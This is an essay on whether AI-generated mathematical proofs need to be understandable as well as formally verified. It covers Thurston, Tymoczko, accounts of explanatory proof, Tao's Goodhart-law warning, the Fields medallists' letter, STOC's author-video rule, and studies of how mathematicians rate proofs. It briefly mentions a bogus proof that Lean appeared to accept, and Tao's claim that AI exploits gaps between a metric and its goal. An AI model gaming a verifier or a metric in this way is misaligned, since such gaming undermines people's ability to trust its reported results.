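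A bare "yes" also doesn't show when the formal statement differs from the intended one. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula that, for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its interior has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Mathematicians debated such counterexamples for about a century before they worked out which solids the theorem should cover. With only a certificate, they would have had no argument to examine for hidden assumptions.

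Making the statement easier to read can reduce much of this danger, even if no one reads the proof. Hales's team avoided a general definition of density and wrote the Kepler conjecture as a claim about counting balls. For any arrangement of non-overlapping balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² balls have their centres within distance r of a fixed point. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible beside the first, which gives Kepler's density. A mathematician can compare this with the original conjecture without reading the half-million lines of proof. However, the team also translated another statement by hand from one proof assistant to another and used it as an assumption, which Hales calls the project's "weakest link".

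DeMillo and Lipton also object that a formal proof only replaces trust in people with trust in software. Two months after the Collatz "disproof", the security company Trail of Bits illustrated this risk in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) with a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean appeared to accept. Readers would struggle to spot the same trick in millions of lines, so Lean's additional kernels are a more realistic defence than reading the proof.

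Finally, a "yes" does little to help mathematicians decide what to ask next. The mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true, and argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson explain that this is because mathematicians invent many of their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. Morrison's use of AI avoids some of this problem, because the mathematician still has to think of B and prove that it leads to C. But if she learns from the machine only that A does not imply B, she doesn't know how to change B. A readable counterexample might show her which assumption to add.

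### Where nobody needs to read the proof

The view holds up well for software, provided that people can read the specification and test the code it does not cover. It also holds for a mathematician deciding whether to continue with a plan, and for anyone who needs an established theorem as a step in another argument. For these uses, a system that learned only from whether a proof checker accepted its proofs would do as well as one that wrote beautifully, so its designers would have no reason to teach it what readers find difficult.

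Some users of a theorem may need only to know that it is true, while others need more. Many papers prove results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them at once, even if nobody who wrote them read the proof. DeMillo and Lipton see little gain in this, since the papers were already valid as conditional results and nobody systematically goes back to edit them. But someone who needs one of the results without the condition would still benefit. A number theorist who hoped to learn something new about prime numbers from the proof would need to be able to read it.

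## The view that a proof must explain

In 1994 William Thurston published *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a reply to two critics who had complained about gaps in his work on three-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians still quote the essay in arguments about machine proofs. Thurston thought that asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that theorems are what mathematicians produce. He preferred to ask how mathematicians help people understand mathematics. On this view, theorems and proofs are a means to understanding, and a correct proof that leaves every reader as puzzled as before serves only part of its purpose.

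### Correct theorems that drove people away

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. He first worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the skins of an onion. He quickly proved several major theorems. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of it because Thurston was solving so many of its problems.

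He thought good questions remained, and he blamed his papers, which were hard to follow for anyone who did not already see the subject his way. He also thought he had misjudged other mathematicians, giving them mostly answers when they wanted to understand foliations for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into teaching people how he thought, and a large community grew up around the subject. His critics had called some of this same work a roadblock, so the example is open to dispute. But his theorems on foliations, which were correct and did not involve computers, came quickly and with too little explanation.

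Yehuda Rav, who imagined the oracle that answers every mathematical question, argued in his 1999 paper *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* that mathematical knowledge lies mainly in proofs, because proofs contain the methods. He compared proofs to the roads of a bus network and theorems to the stops. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Early attempts to prove it failed but helped to create sieve methods, which number theorists later used for many other problems. If an oracle had confirmed the conjecture in 1900, mathematicians would have had much less reason to invent these methods.

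Mathematicians also often find new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law about which remainders square numbers can leave when divided by a prime. He kept looking for new proofs partly because he wanted a method that would also work for cubes and fourth powers.

Rav's argument tells against a bare "yes" more than against machine proofs as such, since a machine's proof may well contain new methods.

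### Whether a person must be able to survey a proof

In 1979, three years after Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko listed three features that people expect of a proof: it convinces mathematicians, it could in principle be formalized, and a person can survey it, meaning check it from beginning to end. Appel and Haken's proof lacked the last feature, because only a computer had checked one of its main lemmas. Mathematicians believed the lemma because they believed that the machine had run correctly, which is the kind of reason a physicist has for trusting an experiment. Tymoczko did not reject the theorem, but he argued that anyone who accepted it had changed what "proof" means.

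Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon to show what worried him. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs. Later he begins to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself. The other Martians can't reconstruct these arguments, but they accept his results because of his reputation, and "Simon says" becomes a normal step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, except that people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

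That evidence has become much better since he wrote. Anyone can test Lean's kernel by running it or writing a separate one, which nobody could do with Simon. The philosopher Paul Teller also objected, in 1980, that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking it. Teller argued that people need to survey a proof only to tell whether it is correct, and that it is just as much a proof if they can tell another way. Tymoczko's argument is therefore much less convincing now as an argument about certainty.

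It is also possible to survey a proof without understanding it. You can check a page of long division line by line and learn nothing about numbers. With the experts' comments, AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 is more or less legible, but it doesn't explain why the answer is 2.

### One sum, two proofs

A small theorem shows the difference. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses induction. For n = 1 the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1, which is correct. Suppose it holds for some number k. Adding the next number, k + 1, to the sum gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. This is the formula for k + 1, so the formula holds for every n.

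The other proof writes the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards:

```
  1  +    2    +    3    + … +  n
  n  + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … +  1
```

When the numbers from 1 to n are written in a row above the same numbers in reverse, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. The two rows together therefore total n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) makes the same point with the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time verifies that the total is 5,050, but seeing a hundred columns of 101 lets a person understand why.

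Both proofs are short, correct and easy to read, but only the second shows where the formula comes from. The induction needs the formula before it can start, much as AlphaProof needed Gemini's guess at an answer. The pairing also shows that the result depends on how the numbers are spaced. If they are evenly spaced, one row goes up by as much as the other goes down, so every column has the same total. For 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, each column adds up to 19, and the sum is 4 × 19/2 = 38. For the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17, so the method fails. Induction proves the formula for squares just as easily as the one for whole numbers, and doesn't show that the two cases differ.

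The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally can't explain what they prove. One could also prove the formula by starting from n = 5 and working both upwards and downwards. If the usual proof explains the case n = 5 by way of n = 1, this one explains n = 1 by way of n = 5, and the explanations are circular. One can resist this argument, since people build the whole numbers upwards from the first one, not outwards from 5. But few people who see both proofs of the sum would say that the induction taught them more.

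### Three accounts of explanation

Philosophers have tried to say in general what the second proof has and the first lacks.

Mark Steiner, who discussed the same sum in 1978, proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property, which distinguishes the thing in the theorem from other members of its family. A reader can then swap in another member, run the proof again, and get a new theorem. In the pairing proof, the property is the even spacing, and replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, 8, 11, 14 changes the total in a way the proof makes obvious. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some good explanations don't work like this. Their examples included the intermediate value theorem, which states that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero somewhere. The standard proof seems to show why this is true, but it is hard to say which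 property to vary.

In the 1980s, Philip Kitcher proposed that a proof explains if it belongs to the best collection of arguments in its subject. The best collection derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, as long as the patterns are strict enough that not just anything fits them. Pairing does well by this standard, because one pattern covers every sum of evenly spaced numbers.

In 2008 Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu described a problem for Kitcher's account. The logician Alfred Tarski had devised a single procedure that settles every statement of a certain elementary kind about addition, multiplication and order among the real numbers. No collection of proofs could use fewer patterns than one that runs this procedure every time. Yet the mathematician Gregory Brumfiel, who wrote a book on the geometry of such statements, insisted on other proofs because he wanted proofs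 that explain. Lean's `omega` tactic does a similar job for simpler statements about whole numbers, but people don't use it to learn why a statement is true.

Lange's own account, published in 2014, starts from what strikes people about a theorem. Typing three digits in a line on a calculator keypad, in any row, column or diagonal, forwards and then backwards gives a number such as 123321 or 159951. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Sixteen separate divisions would prove this, but it would still look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that digits in a line are evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 × 37. The theorem is striking because all sixteen numbers share this divisor, and the second proof treats them all in the same way. Lange's idea fits Ian Stewart's complaint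 that the four-colour proof made the answer look like a coincidence, as well as AlphaProof's long list of cases for problem 6.

The difficulty is that different things strike different people. A specialist may see a pattern that a student misses, and the same proof would then explain the theorem only to the specialist. Lange accepts that asking for an explanatory proof makes no sense if the theorem has no striking feature. That seems too strong, since people often want to know why a dull statement is true.

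None of the three accounts is generally accepted. Philosophers have also relied heavily on their own sense of which proofs explain, and researchers have only recently begun to compare that sense with the judgments of working mathematicians. Still, the sum shows that the distinction is real and that a kernel can't detect it.

### Tao's chain of goals

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* is based on a lecture Terence Tao gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He arrived at his five stages by starting with the simplest goal for mathematics, to solve as many open problems as possible, and asking what would go wrong if people pursued only that goal.

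If the goal were only to generate solutions, a great many would be wrong. Tao noted that any mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So the goal has to include verification. But a machine could then produce a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who asked for it, so the goal also has to include communicating the proof clearly. Tao thinks that a paper can be too smoothly written to learn from, so he adds digestion by other mathematicians. In the last stage, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest and the most valuable. It also produced much of the mathematics that AI systems trained on.

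Nobody used to need such a list, because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which others then developed, taught to students and wrote books about. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of the other things mathematicians cared about. Tao expects AI to break this connection, and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. His reasons are that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure, and that AI companies earn money and attention from the same achievements that mathematicians had been counting. He predicts a series of backlogs, with proofs arriving faster than people can check them, checked proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and published proofs faster than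 the community can absorb them.

Tao then proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He wrote in August that a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain might soon appear, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

Tao's rule is looser than Tymoczko's. It excludes a proof whose overall strategy nobody knows, but allows as much calculation as the strategy requires. When Haken lectured in Toronto, he could not have taken his audience through the computer's cases, but he could explain what they were for and why they settled the question. Hales could do the same for the Kepler conjecture. Both proofs therefore pass Tao's test and fail Tymoczko's.

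Some theorems may not have much of an explanation to find. For example, it is possible to colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour, but this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The 2016 proof is a computer search whose certificate takes up about 200 terabytes, according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025). A mathematician can give an excellent talk on how the search worked, so the result passes Tao's test, but she can't tell the audience why the colouring first fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

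Yu and Jia propose that every proof should have at least one condensed version that a given reader can check in the time she has, without losing more of the meaning than she is willing to lose. However, they have no agreed way to measure lost meaning, and they concede that some proofs may have no such version. If so, mathematics would divide into parts that people can and can't understand.

### Answers, solutions and the theorem economy

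De Toffoli and Duede ask for more than Tao does. In *After Math*, written in September, days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, they compared the result to the answer 42, which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives to life, the universe and everything. OpenAI had supplied much more than a number, including a manuscript and Lean code, but in their view it had given an answer and not yet a solution. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, says on its website that a proof matters because it gives understanding as well as certainty.

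After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede returned to the subject in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians constantly trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them could check an argument alone. That is impossible if people can't follow the proof, which is similar to Tymoczko's worry about Simon.

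This view depends heavily on the phrase "in principle". Long before AI, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to roughly ten thousand journal pages, and hardly anyone could have checked it alone. The Riemann proof is easier to check in one respect, because anyone with a large enough computer can run it through a kernel. But it differs from the classification, parts of which many people understood and could explain to others. Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

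David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, blames his own profession for some of the trouble. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he describes a system in which mathematicians earn jobs and prestige by proving hard theorems. They get no credit for new definitions, and writing that explains mathematics hurts their standing. He distinguishes "official" mathematics, the formal derivation of theorems from axioms, from a "secret" mathematics of intuition and mental images. In his view, the secret kind is why people do official mathematics and how they succeed at it.

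He offers his own work as evidence. In one paper he never submitted to a journal, his second-best theorem was easy to prove and even to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding the definitions that made it simple. One of those definitions later became the "magic ingredient" in his solution of a well-known problem. That solution made his reputation, though he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. Others have since cited the paper dozens of times and developed its language in a 700-page book.

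If Bessis is right, a machine that proves theorems competes with mathematicians for what earns them credit but leaves much of their real work untouched. He writes in his subtitle that AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it. One man's account of two papers can't establish how often definitions matter more than proofs, and in some fields people struggle for years with statements whose definitions were never in doubt. But his diagnosis explains why the demand for understanding became so loud only in 2026, since mathematicians had long said they valued understanding while hiring one another for the theorems they proved.

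### The Fields Medallists' letter

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories wrote that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, and that the companies' race to do so harms mathematics. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If companies rush to announce solutions and no mathematician takes up the work, the ideas in them "would never become fully alive". By September 16, more than 7,000 people had endorsed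 the declaration.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. He thinks both temperaments are good for the subject, and did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that theirs was wrong. This is a serious objection to the letter's premise, because if many mathematicians have always cared most about the answer, then understanding is one of several goals of the profession, and Tao himself lists at least seven.

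In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn makes an argument that should also appeal to people who care only about answers. Cohn argues that nobody can cleanly separate mathematics from its uses, with users asking questions and mathematicians returning answers. People who lack the relevant understanding don't know what they need to ask. This limits the case for the bare "yes". Morrison's mathematician knows how to use one, but an engineer with a vague problem and access to an excellent theorem prover may not.

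Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other criticisms of the letter. In one, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but finds the complaint strange coming from a profession that has always counted papers. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to change what universities reward. In the other, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that groups of mathematicians can work together on a machine's proof as they do on a long human one.

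### Whether this changes the meaning of "proof"

Nguyen also argues that the idea of a valid proof has always changed, and that it already includes computer calculations and arguments spread over thousands of pages. A less friendly version of this reply is that mathematicians have changed their standard because machine-found proofs now meet the official definition, and people who once defended that definition have discovered that they wanted something else. The magazine that published De Toffoli and Duede's article on the Riemann hypothesis introduces their view as a "radical new definition".

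By the official definition, which goes back about a century to David Hilbert, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis has an exceptionally complete proof. Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student at Stanford, recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that this definition let mathematicians boast that their subject, unlike the sciences, did not depend on anybody's agreement. But he calls the boast "a convenient lie", and he knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper written in Hilbert's system.

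The demand for understanding predates 2026. Tymoczko, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made versions of it in 1979, and Thurston did in 1994, when no machine was close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Tymoczko thought that the people who accepted the four-colour theorem, rather than those who demanded understanding, were changing the definition of proof.

The objection still has some force, because those people prevailed, and mathematicians now count both the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture as proved. They can't consistently accept those results and say that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved just because nobody has followed the whole argument. De Toffoli and Duede come close to saying this when they put "proof" in quotation marks, and the objection succeeds against them on that point.

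This objection is much weaker against Tao. He grants that a verified proof is correct, and his rule is about whether the mathematicians have finished their work and should publish it. His word "incomplete" is a little misleading, since a proof that fails his test can later pass it unchanged if someone learns to explain it.

### From opinion to rule

Institutions have begun to act on this view. The mildest example is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands and appeared on June 2, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Fields Medallist Peter Scholze welcomed it in a University of Edinburgh announcement and said that the goal of mathematical research is human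 understanding.

The declaration says that people expect a proof to provide the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why the conclusion is true. It also holds that nobody should in principle need secret knowledge or private equipment to understand a mathematical argument. The declaration is not binding, but it recommends that professional organisations set standards for results obtained with automated tools. It says only that these standards "might include" requiring human descriptions of the central arguments. Formal verification is on the same list, so the working group treats explanation and checking as complementary.

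The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and feared that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

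According to its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC enforces the rule by treating a paper as withdrawn if its authors miss the video deadline, which was November 16, 2026. Reviewers may also reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors can use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. The talk should cover the main ideas, the intuition behind the proofs, and the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. This standard is close to Tao's test of an expert-level talk.

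The rule has limits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and a confident speaker can rehearse half an hour of material she only partly understands. The organisers call their policies experiments, and authors will not learn the decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos separate authors who understand their papers from those who don't. The rule also doesn't specify how an author must come to understand a proof, so she can find it herself or spend a month learning one that a machine produced.

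An author who takes the second route would do better with a system that can teach her the proof as well as find it. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows her to use AI in preparing a paper as long as she discloses any substantial use, but it requires every listed author to be human. If the system gives her a correct proof that she can't explain, she has nothing she can safely submit.

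## The view that explaining a proof requires a model of its reader

A system that explains a proof has to decide which steps to spell out and which to skip. An author preparing a STOC video about a machine-found proof might need many steps that a senior specialist would find tedious. This leads to an argument against the idea that a mathematics machine could be useful without any information about people:

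1. Most mathematics is useful only if people understand it.
2. Whether someone understands a proof depends on what she already knows and what she finds surprising.
3. So a system that reliably produces understandable mathematics must carry information about its readers.

The first step has exceptions, such as the theorems behind verified software, but it is plausible for most research mathematics. The third step includes the word "reliably" because a system with no information about readers could still write a clear proof by luck.

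Kumar and Garrabrant described part of this problem in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where they wrote that building a useful system without human models requires turning useful tasks into precise ones that don't depend on people. A kernel makes that possible for proving a theorem, but if the argument above is right, explaining one will always depend on people to some extent.

### Putting a proof into sentences and explaining it

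William Farmer, a professor of computing at McMaster University, separates two tasks that a system might perform on a formal proof. The first is to put the proof into ordinary sentences, which Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, calls relatively easy because a program can replace the formal notation with phrases from a restricted form of English. But like the code, the sentences would serve to certify the theorem, and they would communicate its ideas little better than the code did.

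A faithful translation of a proof may not explain it to the reader. For example, a translation of AlphaProof's induction on the number 12 might begin, "We argue by induction on 12. In the base case, we must prove the original claim." These sentences are grammatical, but the reader still doesn't know what the 12 is for.

Farmer calls the second task autoexplanation, which means automatically turning mathematics written to certify a result into mathematics written to communicate it. He expects this to be much harder than autoformalization, because the system would need to deeply understand both the mathematical context and the target audience.

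Only the second of these requirements supports the argument for reader models. A system needs mathematical knowledge to see that the induction on 12 is pointless, but it doesn't need to know who is reading, since the induction helps nobody. It does need to know something about the audience to decide whether to prove a standard lemma or cite it.

Farmer offers no experiment, and he has a position to defend. He wants mathematicians to state results formally but write many proofs in the traditional way, which would be less attractive if AI could explain formal proofs well. His prediction that good explanations will need human creativity for the foreseeable future is therefore less convincing than his distinction. Even a system that explained proofs well would have to fit its explanations to an audience, and most of that audience can't read the formal version. Farmer roughly estimates that at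 most 1 percent of the people who use mathematics in their work use a proof assistant.

Tao says current AI writing has nearly flawless spelling and grammar, but it often gives too much space to trivialities and too little to the most novel part of a proof, or even obscures that part. Whether a step is trivial or novel depends on what people in the field already know, and a formal proof doesn't record that.

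### Explaining p² − 1 to a schoolchild and an algebraist

A small theorem shows how the best explanation can change with the reader. If p is a prime number greater than 3, then p² − 1 is divisible by 24. For p = 5, 7 and 11, p² − 1 equals 24, 48 and 120.

A schoolchild can understand why p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for any prime p greater than 3 by factoring it into (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are neighbouring even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 must also be divisible by 3. It can't be p, which is a prime greater than 3, so it is one of the other two. The product is therefore divisible by both 8 and 3, and hence by 24.

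An algebraist would rather work modulo 24, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 24. A unit modulo 24 is a remainder that has no factor in common with 24. There are eight: 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. The first four all have squares that leave a remainder of 1:

```
 1² =   1
 5² =  25 =     24 + 1
 7² =  49 = 2 × 24 + 1
11² = 121 = 5 × 24 + 1
```

The other four are 24 minus one of these, so their squares leave the same remainder. Any prime greater than 3 shares no prime factor with 24, so its remainder is a unit and its square leaves a remainder of 1.

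The algebraist's explanation connects the theorem to a broader fact, that the units modulo 24 form a group in which every element is its own inverse, and that 24 is the largest modulus for which this is true. She could easily follow the child's explanation, but it doesn't mention the group. The child would need several lessons to understand hers. A kernel would accept either proof, or a third that tries every remainder from 0 to 23.

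A system can write a proof of a few lines for beginners and ignore who is reading, since both readers can follow the child's version. A research paper written this way would have to cover years of university mathematics before it reached anything new, and a specialist would have to search for the new part.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI systems tend to rebuild an argument from foundations where a person would cite an established result. AI proofs also cite propositions from further back, at a mean distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3 for human proofs. The paper's prediction that this will make the proofs harder to read is an inference from their structure.

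### How detailed a reader model has to be

Reader models vary in how much information they contain about people. The table gives four grades, each with an example of how a system might use it to explain the theorem about p² − 1.

| Reader model | Information in the system | Use in explaining p² − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known results | Definitions and theorems that a class of readers has learned | Explains by factors if units modulo 24 are not on the list |
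| Style learned from human texts | Patterns in how people write for one another | Imitates books for readers at that level |
| Feedback from test readers | Ratings or test scores from a sample of readers | Keeps the version that worked best for the sample |
| Model of one reader | One person's beliefs, gaps and reactions | Starts by showing that 9 is not prime, because this child thinks it is and has noticed that 9² − 1 = 80 |

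The argument shows a need for only the first grade. The child and the algebraist need different explanations mainly because they have learned different things, and a list of what each has learned would be enough to choose between the explanations.

A list of known results can help a little in predicting what a reader will find surprising, since a step that follows immediately from them is probably routine. But an algebraist may know all the relevant theory and still be surprised that 24 is the largest modulus of its kind. A system could learn about such reactions from human texts or test readers, but the argument doesn't show that it must use either.

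The argument is weakest as a case for modelling individual readers. Textbook authors write for thousands of strangers, many of whom learn from the books. Readers can also make up for an explanation that doesn't suit them. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes Tao made when he was much younger. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually began to seek them out.

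A system can also let readers supply some of the information themselves. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for undergraduates in their first proof courses. It links a written proof to a Lean version, so a student can choose a number and see each step worked out for it. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. A student who wonders why x must be greater than 2 can move a slider to x = 2, which gives the prime number 3, and the interface marks the steps that fail.

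The designers had a class of reader in mind, but the interface doesn't need a model of the individual student, because she picks the examples that puzzle her. In a study, 16 participants gave more correct and more detailed answers to comprehension questions with these features than with the written proof and a chatbot. The study was small and covered only simple proofs about numbers, but it suggests that a system can help someone understand a proof without a detailed model of her.

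Even a fixed list of known results is a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition. They treat using human models as a yes-or-no choice that designers should probably make early, and then either model people very well or not at all. A list of standard theorems doesn't fit neatly into that choice, because it is information about people but contains almost nothing about their psychology, which matters for the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

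### Rating a single proof

The second step of the argument is partly a claim about how people respond to proofs, and researchers have begun to study this. If mathematicians broadly agree about which proofs explain, designers might be able to specify once what they agree on, without modelling individuals. If they disagree widely, the best proof would seem to depend on the reader.

In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014), Matthew Inglis, a researcher in mathematics education, and the philosopher Andrew Aberdein asked more than 200 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Mathematicians were more likely to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not too intricate. Whether they found it beautiful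 made little difference. Because the participants rated different proofs, the study couldn't show whether they would agree about the same one.

Inglis and Aberdein tested this in a follow-up, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014). They showed 112 mathematicians, from doctoral students to professors, a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem states that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

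The proof starts with a line through at least two of the points and another of the points not on that line, chosen so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If the line contained three of the points, a new line through the chosen point and one of those three would pass even closer to another of the three. That is impossible because the original pair was the closest, so the line contains exactly two of the points. *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs, describes this one as "simply the best".

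The participants rated the proof on 20 adjectives, four for each dimension and four that rarely describe any proof. Their scores varied widely on every dimension. About 60 percent of participants placed the proof below the midpoint for aesthetics and about 32 percent placed it above. A statistical analysis sorted the participants into three groups. The first group, of 51 people, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and simple. The second, of 25, found it useful but gave it low scores for beauty and precision. The remaining 36 gave it low scores on everything.

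This finding supports the argument less than it seems to, because a reader model is only useful if it can predict how readers differ. Neither research area nor career stage significantly predicted the mathematicians' ratings, and Inglis and Aberdein had no good hypothesis about what did. Knowing that a reader was, say, a senior applied mathematician would hardly have helped a system predict her opinion of this proof.

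The study also provides little direct evidence about explanation, because "explanatory" was not one of the 20 adjectives. Inglis and Aberdein inferred disagreement about how explanatory the proof was from the four dimensions, which were only moderately linked to that word in their first study. They note that they can't generalize from one proof.

### Choosing between two proofs

Later researchers switched to comparative judgement, in which they show people two things at a time and ask only which has more of some quality. People can often make such comparisons without being able to give exact values. For example, they can tell which of two rooms is hotter even if they can't say the temperature of either. The researchers then use a statistical model to turn many of these choices into a score for each item.

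Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs*, used this method to study explanation. They took nine proofs from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*, all showing that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. They recruited 16 mathematicians at the University of Auckland and then repeated the study with 22 at Rutgers University. Each participant saw 20 random pairs of proofs and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the statement holds. The researchers told participants not to think about how a particular audience might receive the proofs.

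The 760 choices produced these scores:

| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges the equation and factors it, in a short narrative | 1.52 |
| One-line | Just states the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Checks 1 and 4, then shows that a third solution would imply 1 = 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
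| Two-column | Factors as in the elementary proof, but in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Expands the cubic as a Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Computes solutions very close to 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

The scores were highly consistent. The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves 1,000 times and compared the scores calculated from each half. The average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.909 between the Auckland and Rutgers scores, and 0.957 between those of pure and applied mathematicians. The equation seems to lack the striking feature that Lange's account requires, but the mathematicians still ranked its proofs consistently.

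*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) explains that this kind of reliability, here 0.947, measures how well the scores from two groups of judges match. It doesn't measure how often two individuals agree. If 60 percent of mathematicians prefer one proof and 40 percent prefer another, two large random groups would nearly always rank the proofs in the same order, even though 40 percent of mathematicians would disagree with that ranking.

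The scores give a better idea of individual choices. Under the statistical model, if two proofs have scores a and b, the chance that someone picks the first is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). A mathematician should therefore pick the elementary proof over the experimental one about 99 percent of the time, over the two-column one about 85 percent, but over the one-line one only about 57 percent. The mathematicians agreed strongly about which proofs were bad and much less about which of the good ones was best.

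Mejía Ramos and colleagues consider the two-column proof mathematically the same as the elementary proof, since both factor the equation in the same way. The two should therefore have had similar scores if the participants had judged only the underlying mathematics, as the instructions intended. The researchers suspect that the extra detail put the mathematicians off, and that some may have been imagining a typical student despite the instructions. Either way, their judgments seem to have depended partly on how easily someone could take in the text.

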